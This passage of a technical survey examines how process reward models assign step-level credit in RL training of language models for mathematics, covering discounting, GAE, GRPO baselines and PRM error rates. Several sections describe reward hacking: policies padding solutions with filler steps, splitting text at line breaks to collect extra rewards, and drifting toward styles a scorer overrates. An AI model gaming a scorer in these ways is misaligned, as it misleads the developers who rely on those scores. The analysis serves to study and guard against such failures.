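| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The third step has by far the lowest score, but its return is positive and higher than the fourth step's. Without a baseline, the update would make this step more likely. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the same is true of any step, however bad, because the sum of such scores is never negative.

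Early steps also receive credit for later ones. With γ = 1, the first step's return is 2.6, and 1.7 of that comes from the three steps after it. Some of this credit may be deserved, since a good setup makes good later steps more likely. But the formula gives the first step this credit whether or not it helped the later steps.

Cheng and colleagues show a nine-step solution from one of their training runs, scored by a PRM that can give negative scores. The first three steps are preliminary thinking about the problem, and their returns are 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The fourth step has a score of 0.90, but its return is −0.17 because several bad steps follow it.

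With γ = 1, the answer reward adds the same amount to every step's return. If α is 0.1, the returns in the example are 1.26, 1.17, 1.09 and 1.06 when the answer is right and 0.26, 0.17, 0.09 and 0.06 when it is wrong, so the answer matters much more than the step scores. At α = 1, the four-step solution earns 2.6 even with a wrong answer, more than the 2.5 for a right two-step solution with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. For scores between 0 and 1, a right solution is certain to earn more than a wrong one of K steps only if αK is less than 1, so α would have to be below 0.025 for solutions of up to forty steps.

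### What the discount factor does

If no step reward exceeds r_max, discounting puts a ceiling on the return:

$$G_t \le r_{\max}\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the reward for each step is at most 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 10 for γ = 0.9 or 100 for γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 there is no such limit, and the range of possible returns grows with the number of steps. This can destabilize training and lets a policy raise its return by padding the solution.

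Discounting also weakens the link between the early steps and the answer. In a forty-step solution with γ = 0.9, the answer reward reaches the first step with a weight of 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016. The early steps often decide the whole approach, but their training signal would come almost entirely from the PRM's scores for the next ten or twenty steps and hardly at all from whether the approach worked.

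In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) treat the undiscounted total as the real goal and γ as a way to reduce noise. They explain that a discount factor below 1 roughly amounts to ignoring effects that take much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps to appear. Because 1/(1 − γ) also sets the ceiling, using γ to lower the ceiling also shortens the policy's horizon by the same factor.

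One way to avoid this is to discount only the step rewards. In the formula that Cheng and colleagues use, γ applies only to the PRM's rewards, and the answer reward contributes an undiscounted advantage to every token, including those in early steps.

The effect of γ also depends on whether it applies per step or per token. The worked example discounts once per step, but many implementations, including that of Cheng and colleagues, add up rewards token by token. If steps are 50 tokens long, a per-token γ of 0.9 leaves about 0.5% of a reward that is one step away. Matching a per-step γ of 0.9 would require a per-token γ of about 0.998. The usual choice of γ = 1 avoids this problem but removes the ceiling.

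### Step rewards with a critic

A critic can correct the positive credit for the third step if it predicts returns well. Suppose it has learned that this policy's steps score 0.7 on average and that solutions to this problem take four steps. With γ = 1, it predicts returns of 2.8, 2.1, 1.4 and 0.7 for the four steps. The third step's return of 0.9 is then 0.5 below the prediction, so the update makes that step less likely. However, the second step also has a negative advantage, 1.7 − 2.1 = −0.4, even though its own score was above average, because its return includes the third step's low score.

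Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed for simulated robots and which PPO commonly uses, controls how far such credit and blame travel. It starts from the surprise at each step, the difference between what the critic expected before the step and what it expects afterwards, counting the reward just received:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, b(s_{t+1}) - b(s_t).$$

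The advantage is a discounted sum of the surprises from this step onward, with a second parameter λ between 0 and 1:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Programs usually compute it backward, using the equivalent form A_t = δ_t + γλA_{t+1}, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives. For the example, still with γ = 1, the results are:

| Step | Step reward | Critic's prediction | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
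|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | +0.20 | +0.14 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | +0.10 | −0.13 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With λ = 1, the advantage is the full return minus the predicted return, so the first two steps are penalized for what came after them. With λ = 0, each step's advantage depends only on its own one-step prediction error, so the two good steps keep positive advantages.

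That makes λ = 0 look better here, but it relies heavily on the critic. This critic always predicts 0.7 for each remaining step, whatever the policy has written. A better critic would lower its prediction as soon as a step led into trouble, so that step would be penalized even with λ = 0. If the prediction doesn't fall, the step's later consequences count for little or nothing when λ is low. Schulman and colleagues point out that λ below 1 biases the update only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas γ below 1 does so regardless. In their walking experiments, λ = 0 did badly, and values between 0.96 and 0.99 worked best for two-legged walking.

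In language models, λ also applies per token, which makes a big difference in long solutions. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied PPO with a reward only for the checked answer. At the usual λ of 0.95, the answer reward has a direct weight of only 0.6% on a token 100 places earlier, so the critic learns little about the early part of a solution. They had also started the critic from a reward model that gave low scores to unfinished text. That made early tokens look better than expected, and the policy learned to write shorter solutions. Training the critic first on a fixed policy's solutions and using λ = 1 for the critic's targets but 0.95 for the policy raised accuracy on a hard mathematics exam from 5.6% to 49.0%. *VAPO* (2025) also recommends λ = 1 for the critic.

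Step rewards shorten the distance between a token and its reward, but little of the reward directly reaches the early tokens of a step. With 50-token steps and λ = 0.95, the first token of a step directly receives about 8% of the step's own reward and 0.6% of the next step's. Any further credit depends on the critic. So although γ = 1 leaves rewards undiscounted, most of the direct credit in a PPO run stays within the step.

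Once the advantages are computed, the update applies them to the tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning share one update rule and differ in the coefficient on each token. In imitation the coefficient is always 1, so every token in the example text becomes more likely. With step rewards, the coefficient can change sign within a single solution.

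### Process-supervised GRPO

GRPO has no critic, so it needs another way to decide what counts as a good step. *DeepSeekMath* pools the step scores from all the solutions in a group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones:

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{r_{i,k} - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})},$$

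where i is the solution, t is the step that contains the token, and **r** is the whole pool of scores. There is no discounting.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, reverse the order. They first add up the later scores to get a return for each step, and then normalize the returns across the group. To compare the two, put the example solution in a group with a better one whose scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. (Real groups are larger.)

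| Solution and method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: step scores | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Example: normalize, then sum | −2.07 | −2.84 | −3.10 | −0.77 |
| Example: sum, then normalize | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.92 | −1.24 |
| Better: step scores | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Better: normalize, then sum | +2.07 | +1.29 | +0.52 | +0.26 |
| Better: sum, then normalize | +1.75 | +0.79 | −0.17 | −1.03 |

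Normalizing first gives the weak third step the most negative advantage. It also lowers the advantages of the two good steps before it, since both sums include its −2.32. Summing first instead favors early steps, because returns shrink as fewer steps remain but the baseline is the same for every position. The last step of the better solution has a good score of 0.8 and still gets −1.03, while the first step of the weaker solution gets +0.90. If all the scores in the group were equal, normalizing first would give every step zero, but summing first would still give early steps positive advantages and late steps negative ones.

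Ye and colleagues also compare each token's remaining return with one baseline for the whole group, in their case the average total return. Their returns combine step rewards, weighted by α, with rewards for the finished text. If all the solutions in a group earn the same final reward, only the step rewards distinguish them, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels α. So a small α doesn't keep the step rewards weak on problems that the policy always gets wrong.

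In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better on two benchmarks with step scores than with one score per solution. A learned reward model supplied the scores in both cases, so the experiment does not show how step scores compare with an exact answer check.

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether adding up later scores helps. They used the PRM only on problems where every sampled solution was wrong. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the version that summed later scores beat the version that used each step's score alone on five of six benchmarks, and both scored zero on the sixth. On 500 competition problems, accuracy was 41.6% with summing and 38.4% without, a difference of 16 problems. They suggest that later steps provide evidence about an earlier one, because a step that looks doubtful may turn out to enable a correct solution. That seems reasonable,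 and it would partly offset the position effect in their normalization.

### Before or after the advantage

All these methods apply the step signal before computing the advantages, but it can also be applied afterwards. Suppose a rule penalizes step 3 of the example by 0.5. If the algorithm subtracts the penalty from the reward and γ is 1, the returns of steps 1, 2 and 3 all fall by 0.5. If it subtracts the penalty from the computed advantage, only step 3 is affected. For an additive term like this one, changing the advantage directly is equivalent to giving the penalty a discount factor of 0 while the other rewards keep theirs.

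The better choice depends on what caused the mistake in step 3. If step 1 led to it, step 1 should receive part of the penalty, and only the early version does this. If the mistake began in step 3, the early version penalizes two sound steps.

Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *C³*, compared the two on language models that act over several turns, either searching a text collection to answer questions or shopping on a simulated website called WebShop. Their step signal comes from simple rules, with no PRM involved. The rules flag malformed actions and search queries that repeat an earlier one. In one version of PPO, a penalty lowers the reward at the end of the turn at fault, before GAE. The alternative, C³, leaves the rewards and the critic alone. It looks for tokens in flagged turns that ended up with a positive advantage and reverses the sign:

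$$\tilde{A}_i = -\kappa_i\, q_i\, A_i.$$

κ_i is the average probability that the policy assigned to the tokens of the flagged action, and q_i is the severity of the fault, set to 0.5 for a near-repeat of a query and 1 for any other fault. The correction is strongest for mistakes to which the policy assigned high probability. Such cases are common, and in one PPO run 29% of the tokens in flagged turns had a positive advantage.

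On seven question-answering benchmarks, plain PPO averaged 47.8%, PPO with the penalty in the reward 47.1%, and PPO with C³ 50.2%. The penalty in the reward seems to have encouraged repeated queries, one of the faults it targeted. They appeared in 0.47% of attempts, compared with 0.16% for plain PPO and 0.06% for C³.

The gap was wider on WebShop. The run with the penalty in the reward reached a success rate of 69.0% and then collapsed to 11.2%, whereas C³ fell from 66.2% to 60.8% late in training. By the end of the collapsed run, 86% of responses hit the length limit, typically partway through a long final stretch of reasoning. The rate of malformed actions stayed fairly stable, so the collapse came from a behavior the rules didn't cover. Jian and colleagues think C³ avoided the collapse because its corrections stay local, but they didn't isolate the cause.

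The evidence for C³ is weaker than the averages suggest. C³ improves on plain PPO by 11.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but by just under a point on average across the other six benchmarks. Plain PPO scored 7.7 points below its starting model on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so part of C³'s gain there comes from avoiding that drop. The reported margins of error come from sampling answers repeatedly, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The baseline is also unclear, because the main text calls plain PPO outcome-only, while the appendix describes a PPO run that receives the same penalties as C³ all at once at the end.

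The two versions also differ in more than timing, because C³ reverses advantages and weights them by the policy's confidence. When Jian and colleagues set κ_i to each token's own probability instead of the average, accuracy fell to 45.2%, below the 47.6% of the run without any correction. Adding the signal after computing the advantage therefore does not always improve accuracy.

Agrawal and colleagues got better results by passing step scores back to earlier steps, while Jian and colleagues did better by keeping the signal local. The findings may be compatible because the signals are so different. A PRM's score for a reasoning step is uncertain, and later steps can show whether that step was useful. A repeated search query is a fault whatever comes next, and earlier steps usually have little to do with it. But neither group tested the other's kind of signal, so this explanation is a guess.

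## Where inconsistent and negative step signals come from

A process reward model (PRM) can give a step the same score in two training runs, yet the update may make that step more likely in one run and less likely in the other. This is partly because the direction of the update depends on where the scoring scale puts zero and how much the baseline subtracts. The scores themselves can also be unreliable, because PRMs miss errors, flag sound steps as wrong, and give the same text different totals depending on how software splits it into steps.

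### Where the scale puts zero

Suppose a developer adds a constant c to every step reward. The PRM still ranks the steps in the same order, but with γ = 1 the return of step t in a K-step solution becomes

$$G'_t = G_t + c\,(K - t + 1).$$

Adding a constant c to every step's reward changes the first step's return by c times the number of steps, so a positive constant favours long solutions and a negative one favours short ones. The table compares the total rewards of a four-step solution whose steps average 0.7 and an eight-step solution whose steps average 0.6, first with scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and then after the developer subtracts 0.5 or 1 from each step's score.

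| Scale of the step reward | Four steps, averaging 0.7 | Eight steps, averaging 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −1 to 0 | −1.2 | −3.2 |

Discounting weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.9, the constant adds 3.4c to the short solution's first return and 5.7c to the long solution's, instead of 4c and 8c.

A group baseline doesn't remove it either. If c is 0.5, the offset adds 2 to the short solution and 4 to the long one, and subtracting the average of 3 leaves −1 and +1. A critic does better if it can predict how many steps remain, but a step that makes the solution longer than predicted still gets the extra reward. The process-supervised GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* cancels the constant exactly, because it subtracts the mean of all the group's step scores before adding them up. Extra steps then raise a solution's total if they score above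 that mean and lower it if they score below.

When a scorer rates each step's correctness, any choice of zero point biases how much the policy writes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a true but useless remark scores about 0.97, so the policy gains almost a full point for each one it adds. Subtracting 0.97 from every score would make such remarks worthless, but then a sound step could earn at most 0.03, nearly every total would be negative, and the policy would do best by writing as little as possible.

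### What the baseline subtracts

Training makes a correct step less likely when its reward falls below the baseline. Developers often want this, since a correct step can still be worse than the alternatives. It becomes a problem when the difference from the baseline has little to do with the step's quality.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small score difference into a strongly negative step signal. Suppose four one-step solutions score 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97. After GRPO's normalization, the last has an advantage of −1.41, the same as if the scores were 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. A PRM can hardly measure a difference of 0.01 reliably, but in the first group that difference affects the update as much as the difference between a good step and a blunder would.

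The number of steps can also flip the sign. Cheng and colleagues found this while developing PURE, a training method that reweights the step scores so that they add up to roughly the lowest score in the solution. One baseline they tried subtracts the average step reward of the other solutions from every step. Leaving out the answer reward and discounting, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{j \ge t} \left( r^*_{i,j} - b_i \right), \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{k \ne i} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{l} r^*_{k,l},$$

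where r* is a reweighted step reward, G is the number of solutions in the group, and n_k is the number of steps in solution k. Because the total of the reweighted rewards doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the total subtracted does, solutions with more steps lose more. For example, here are three solutions that all have a total of 0.6:

| Steps in the solution | Total reward | Subtracted per step | Advantage of the first step |
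|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.11 | +0.38 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.23 | −1.20 |

The PRM rates the three solutions equally, but the update favours the one with two steps. In training, this baseline drove the policy to write solutions as one enormous step. (If the totals were negative, the bias would run the other way.)

Cheng and colleagues replaced it with a baseline that they subtract once from each token's return, however many steps follow. To compute it, they add up the returns of all the tokens in each of the other solutions and divide by the maximum length, 8,192 tokens in their runs, rather than the actual length. Subtracting the baseline only once removes the penalty on steps, but dividing by the maximum length makes the baseline very small. For example, a 400-token solution with a return of 0.6 contributes at most 0.03. The sign of the step signal then depends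 almost entirely on where zero falls on the PRM's scale.

### How often PRMs find the first error

The remaining problems come from the scores. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of how well a scorer locates mistakes. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, and human experts marked the earliest error in each solution or judged it correct. Three experts checked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same result. *ProcessBench* excludes solutions on which no three agreed, which contributed to an overall discard rate of about 30%. Even among the flawed solutions it kept to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed only 47.8% of the time, although they had the reference solution.

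The two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025 are still common reference points, although the 4-billion-parameter scorer in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* has since outperformed both. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result in a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). The table gives the rates used to calculate the two PRMs' average F1 scores of 73.5 and 78.3.

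| Problems | 7B: finds the first error | 7B: passes sound solutions | 72B: finds the first error | 72B: passes sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 72.0% | 96.4% | 78.7% | 97.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 68.0% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 55.7% | 85.5% | 67.9% | 82.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 55.2% | 83.0% | 64.8% | 78.8% |

On the hardest problems, the smaller PRM misses or misplaces the first error in 45% of flawed solutions and flags a step in 17% of sound ones. Those sound solutions average 7.4 steps, so the false-alarm rate is about 2.5% per step. If false alarms occurred independently at that rate, a sound forty-step solution would contain at least one 64% of the time.

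A scorer can locate a mistake correctly without understanding it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that picked the same faulty step as the human experts in a problem about handshakes, then changed the answer to 22 when it should have been 12. The paper therefore requires models to give a valid correction as well as the right location.

### When the answer and the steps disagree

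A failed solution usually begins with several correct steps, so high scores for those steps are normal and even desirable. Low scores in successful solutions are harder to interpret, because either the PRM or the answer check could be misleading.

Suppose a policy simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, an invalid step that happens to give the right answer, 1/4. The answer reward is 1 and the group average is 0.5, so the answer contributes +0.5 to the step's advantage. The PRM scores the step 0.05 where the average is 0.8, which contributes −0.75. If the two signals have equal weight, the total is −0.25 and the step becomes less likely. If the PRM's weight is 0.1 and the answer's is 1, the total is about +0.43 and the step becomes more likely.

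In Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench, experts found errors in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a PRM from answer labels, assuming that every step in a right-answer solution is right. To test how much this assumption matters, it replaces up to 20% of the right-answer training solutions with flawed ones. That range includes the error rate on MATH but not the higher rates on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

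These figures, combined with the detection rates of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, show whether to trust the step scores or the final answer when they conflict. Of the 200 right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, 7 contain an error, and the PRM locates 3 of these. It also flags a step in 7 of the 193 sound solutions. Among the right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems, it locates the first error in 145 of the 259 flawed ones and flags a step in 41 of the 241 sound ones. So when this PRM flags a step in a right-answer solution, it is usually wrong on easy problems and usually right on hard ones. Developers who discard step scores that disagree with the answer would lose many correct detections on the hard problems.

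Some PRMs' scores rarely conflict with the correctness of the final answer because these models have learned to score mainly the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the open PRMs they tested gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern. The reward methods it tested gave correct answers about the same reward whether or not the reasoning was right, and gave wrong answers about the same low reward either way.

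Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how a model gets right answers from unsound reasoning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model by rewarding only its final answers. In the 2025 preprint, human checkers judged 38% of the model's right-answer solutions unsound (152 of 403). A Miracle Step is a jump to a correct result that nothing before it supports. In one example, the model fails twice to solve an equation for two unknown functions, then writes down the correct pair, tests it for n = 1 and concludes that it holds for every n.

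Yuan and colleagues suspect that the model remembers such answers. When they made it answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the Miracle Step cases and 63% of the other unsound solutions. This fits the memory explanation, but many competition answers are small whole numbers, so 64 guesses could include the right one by chance. Yuan and colleagues describe the evidence as a correlation.

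Only 21 of the 131 unsound solutions that were classified fell under Miracle Steps. The largest group, with 34, skipped a precondition, for instance by dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 15 contained a mistake that didn't affect the answer. A strict marker would fault many human solutions for the same things, so the 38% includes untidy work as well as guesswork.

The strictness of the check may also explain a result that seems to contradict that of Yuan and colleagues. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare solutions to 500 MATH problems with reference solutions, and found that the answer and the reasoning were almost always either both right or both wrong. Yuan and colleagues used the same model as a judge but told it which kinds of flaw to look for. It missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that people had judged unsound, but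 it also rejected 93 of the 555 that people had accepted.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* attributes its low rate in mathematics to the large number of possible answers, which makes it hard to be right by accident. Checking the answer is least reliable when the policy can guess it, and the paper found far more disagreement when models had to say which of two responses was better and explain why. Gemini 2.5 Pro paired a correct choice with a flawed explanation 26% of the time, and one 7-billion-parameter model did so 44% of the time.

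Stronger models also reach right answers through unsound reasoning. Yuan and colleagues collected 32 problems that their trained model had never solved with sound reasoning. On these problems, the reasoning was unsound in 4 of the 29 right answers from GPT-5 and 12 of the 25 from o4-mini, both 2025 models. The rates would be lower on ordinary problems.

Yuan and colleagues then trained the model with a different reward, a single score for how well the whole solution meets a rubric written for that problem. Gemini's count of Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. The share of problems on a hard exam with at least one sound, correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The new model gives more right answers, but human checks suggest a smaller change in the overall rate of unsound solutions among them. The checkers judged 153 of the new model's 457 right-answer solutions (33%) unsound.

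### After the first error

Once a solution contains an error, it is no longer clear what "correct" means for the steps that follow. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 when x is 3. The next lines may apply algebra correctly to the wrong number.

Two reasonable scorers could disagree about the steps that follow a mistake. Suppose a six-step solution goes wrong at step 2. A scorer that only checks whether each step follows from the ones before it might give 0.05 to step 2 and 0.9 to each of the others, for a total of 4.55. A scorer that also marks down every step built on the mistake might give 0.9 to step 1 and 0.05 to each of the other five, for a total of 1.15. Either scorer would give a flawless solution 5.4. The position of the mistake affects the total only under the second rule, where an earlier mistake lowers it more.

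PRMs seldom learn either rule, because their developers leave the steps after the first error out of the training data. Lightman and colleagues' labellers mostly stopped at the first bad step. Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first one labelled wrong, to avoid confusing the model. ProcessBench doesn't test these later steps either, since it only counts the location of the first error. But reinforcement learning does use their scores, and there are many of these steps. Flawed OlympiadBench solutions average about nine steps, and the first error often falls between the second and the sixth.

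This gap in the training data matters most for self-correction. Suppose the policy writes "x = 2", which scores 0.05, and then "No, that should be x = 3", which scores 0.95. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two steps total 1.00, slightly more than the 0.95 for writing x = 3 straight away. On a scale from −1 to 1, the scores become −0.9 and +0.9, so the two steps total 0, while writing x = 3 straight away scores 0.9. The scale's zero point therefore determines whether the policy gains by making mistakes and correcting them. On either scale, the summed return also credits the mistake with the reward for the correction.

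A PRM trained without examples of repairs may also score a repair badly, because its training did not cover text that follows an error. Some PRMs can handle such text. Yuan and colleagues tested one of them, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, on picking out the unsound solutions among those with right answers. Even with the most favourable threshold, it reached an F1 of only 0.38, while their rubric scorer reached 0.69.

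Checking a solution also adds steps that can contain errors. After the rubric training, the policy wrote longer solutions with more verification, and the number of harmless errors rose from 67 to 118. Many were in side calculations that didn't affect the answer. If a PRM penalizes every error, a policy can avoid some penalties by checking less.

### Text unlike the training data

Lightman and colleagues found that their PRM still worked on new exam questions, which suggested that it could tolerate some change in its input, although the style of the solutions had not changed. Reinforcement learning does change the style, since models trained to reason at length interrupt themselves, try alternatives and recheck results. Liu and colleagues list changes in subject, difficulty and reasoning format as conditions under which reward models often get worse.

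*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested the effect of style using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM and seven language models. Three were reasoning models that think at length before answering (Qwen3-8B, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b), and four were ordinary mathematical models. At each step the model wrote five candidates, and the one the PRM scored highest became part of the solution. For two of the three benchmarks, the table compares the resulting accuracy with that of a single ordinary attempt.

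| Model | MATH-500, alone | MATH-500, with PRM | OlympiadBench, alone | OlympiadBench, with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 40% | 54.6% | 17% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 36% | 48.0% | 11% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 74% | 72.8% | 51% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 72% | 70.0% | 47% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 54% | 49.4% | 24% | 41.5% |

Across the three benchmarks, the PRM helped the ordinary models in all twelve comparisons and hurt the reasoning models in eight of nine. Picking one of the five candidates at random would be the same as an ordinary attempt, so in those eight cases the PRM's choices were slightly worse than random. The drops are small, at most 4.6 percentage points, and could partly be chance. The exception, a 17.5-point gain for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench, is hard to explain. It is the largest gain in the study,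 although the paper concludes that the PRM fails to help reasoning models.

Dontsov and colleagues then trained linear models to predict the PRM's final score from the activity in each of its layers. For text from ordinary models, the early layers predicted almost nothing, and the prediction improved gradually in later layers. For text from reasoning models, the second layer already accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the score. Early layers mostly carry surface information, so this suggests that the score depends heavily on how the text looks.

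They also used a network called a sparse autoencoder to split the activity in a middle layer into thousands of features, and found 50 that were consistently more active on text from reasoning models. Of these, 40 responded to formatting such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, and 10 to mathematical content. This is only limited evidence that formatting affects the scores, because they selected the features for telling the two kinds of text apart, and formatting is an obvious difference between them. They don't report switching the features off to see whether the scores change, so the PRM might detect the formatting without using it.

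Reinforcement learning itself may not be the cause, since DeepSeekMath-7B had also gone through it, though without learning to reason at length, and the PRM helped it as much as the others. The study tests the selection of steps from finished models, so it doesn't show how a policy would change if it trained on these scores. But if a policy started out writing like Mathstral and ended up writing like Qwen3, the PRM would apparently lose its ability to rank the policy's steps.

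### Where one step ends

Most training software ends a step at a blank line, so the policy partly controls how many rewards it receives. Suppose the policy writes "5x = 2(3x − 7), so 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14" as a single step and the PRM scores it 0.9. If the policy puts each equation in its own paragraph and each scores 0.95, the total reward for the same text is 2.85.

Models use blank lines very differently. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions had many short fragments while others packed several pieces of reasoning into one long paragraph. To give their experts comparable steps, they removed all the line breaks and had a 72-billion-parameter model insert new ones. This was sensible for a benchmark, but ProcessBench therefore measures PRMs on solutions that have been re-split into more uniform steps. In reinforcement learning, the PRM usually scores the steps as the policy divided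 them.

Liu and colleagues describe several alternatives, including merging neighbouring steps, placing boundaries according to the model's confidence, and scoring every token. The main problem, however, is adding the scores. Correctness probabilities combine by multiplication, so a total of 2.85 doesn't measure anything. Their logarithms can be added, so a perfectly calibrated scorer would give the passage the same total log-probability wherever the breaks fell. But that total would never be above zero, which again favours short solutions.

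The implicit PRM avoids the problem differently. Its score for a solution is a sum over tokens, so regrouping the tokens into different steps can't change the total. Step boundaries affect only how that total is divided among the steps.

Real PRMs may also score a passage differently when its layout changes. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tests PRMs on solutions restructured without changing the final answer, and challenges the common assumption that scores remain a stable measure of correctness under such changes.

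### Noise and bias

A step score can be wrong by a lot and do little harm, or wrong by a little and ruin a training run. It helps to write the score as

$$s = q + b + \varepsilon,$$

where q is the step's true quality, b is an error that depends on some recognizable property of the step, and ε is an error unrelated to anything the policy does. Training adds up updates from a great many steps. If the random errors are typically 0.3 in size and independent, their average over 1,000 steps is only about 0.01. If the PRM gives an extra 0.05 to every step that opens with "Let us verify", the average is still 0.05 after 1,000 steps or a million, and the update makes that opening more common.

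The policy can exploit an error only if it controls what causes the error. Suppose a PRM scores every step too low on hard problems, which can happen when its labels come from rollouts. The policy can't make the problem easier, and a baseline taken from other solutions to the same problem removes the error if all the solutions have the same number of steps. If the number varies, the error acts as a negative offset and favours short solutions. The policy directly controls line breaks, length, layout and tone, so errors that depend on these are more dangerous.

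A discriminative PRM is a fixed function, so it makes the same error every time it reads the same text. Its errors are therefore also less random than the formula suggests, and they average out only while the policy writes varied text. When training narrows the policy to a few phrasings, the errors on those phrasings repeat and bias the PRM's scores for the text the policy now writes.

Process reward models (PRMs) are usually trained on solutions that labellers mark only up to the first error. A flawed solution therefore supplies several good steps and only one bad one, so a PRM defaults to a high score for steps it can't classify. As a result, strange or empty text can get a fairly high score.

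PRMs also judge each step by how well it fits the preceding steps, and Rezaei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) warn in *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* that PRMs can reward steps that merely read well in context. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a possible effect of this in a model with half a billion parameters. When trained on step rewards alone, the model often contradicted itself over the course of a solution, although the individual steps seemed plausible. Training on answer rewards alone led more often to errors in derivation and arithmetic.

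Accuracy on ProcessBench doesn't distinguish noise from bias, because it measures how many errors a PRM makes, not whether they follow a pattern. The unsupervised PRM built by Gadetsky and colleagues ranks far from the top of that benchmark, but two of the three policies they trained on its scores alone finished without any sign of reward hacking. The matching PRM trained on human labels broke down in fewer than 50 iterations with one of those two policies. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't fully explained the difference, but one would expect it if the supervised PRM's errors were easier for a policy to find and repeat.

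## What policies do when trained on step scores

Training a policy on a PRM's scores can raise those scores greatly without improving the policy's mathematics. The resulting solutions depend largely on how the algorithm combines the step scores. If the algorithm adds them up, solutions tend to fill with useless steps or stop before the hard part. If it counts only the lowest or the last score, solutions tend to shrink to one safe line or drift toward a style that the PRM scores highly.

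### Padding

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with PPO to compare several rewards. Their PRM was a success scorer of the same size, trained on hard rollout labels from a 7-billion-parameter completer. The table gives the policy's accuracy on the MATH competition problems, first when it always picks the most probable token and then when it samples.

| Reward | Accuracy, most probable token | Accuracy, sampling |
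|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Answer reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Answer reward and a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Answer reward and raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Answer reward and normalized step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Answer reward and normalized step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |

A single epoch (one pass over the training problems) with raw step scores left the policy less than half as accurate as it had been before training. The run with the answer reward alone lasted five epochs, so the table compares results from different points in training. Gao and colleagues chose the early result because accuracy fell further after it, so the table understates the loss of accuracy. Normalizing the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the decline until the third epoch.

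The weights go a long way toward explaining this. A right answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its score. Six filler steps scored 0.9 are therefore worth more than a right answer:

$$6 \times 0.9 = 5.4 > 5.$$

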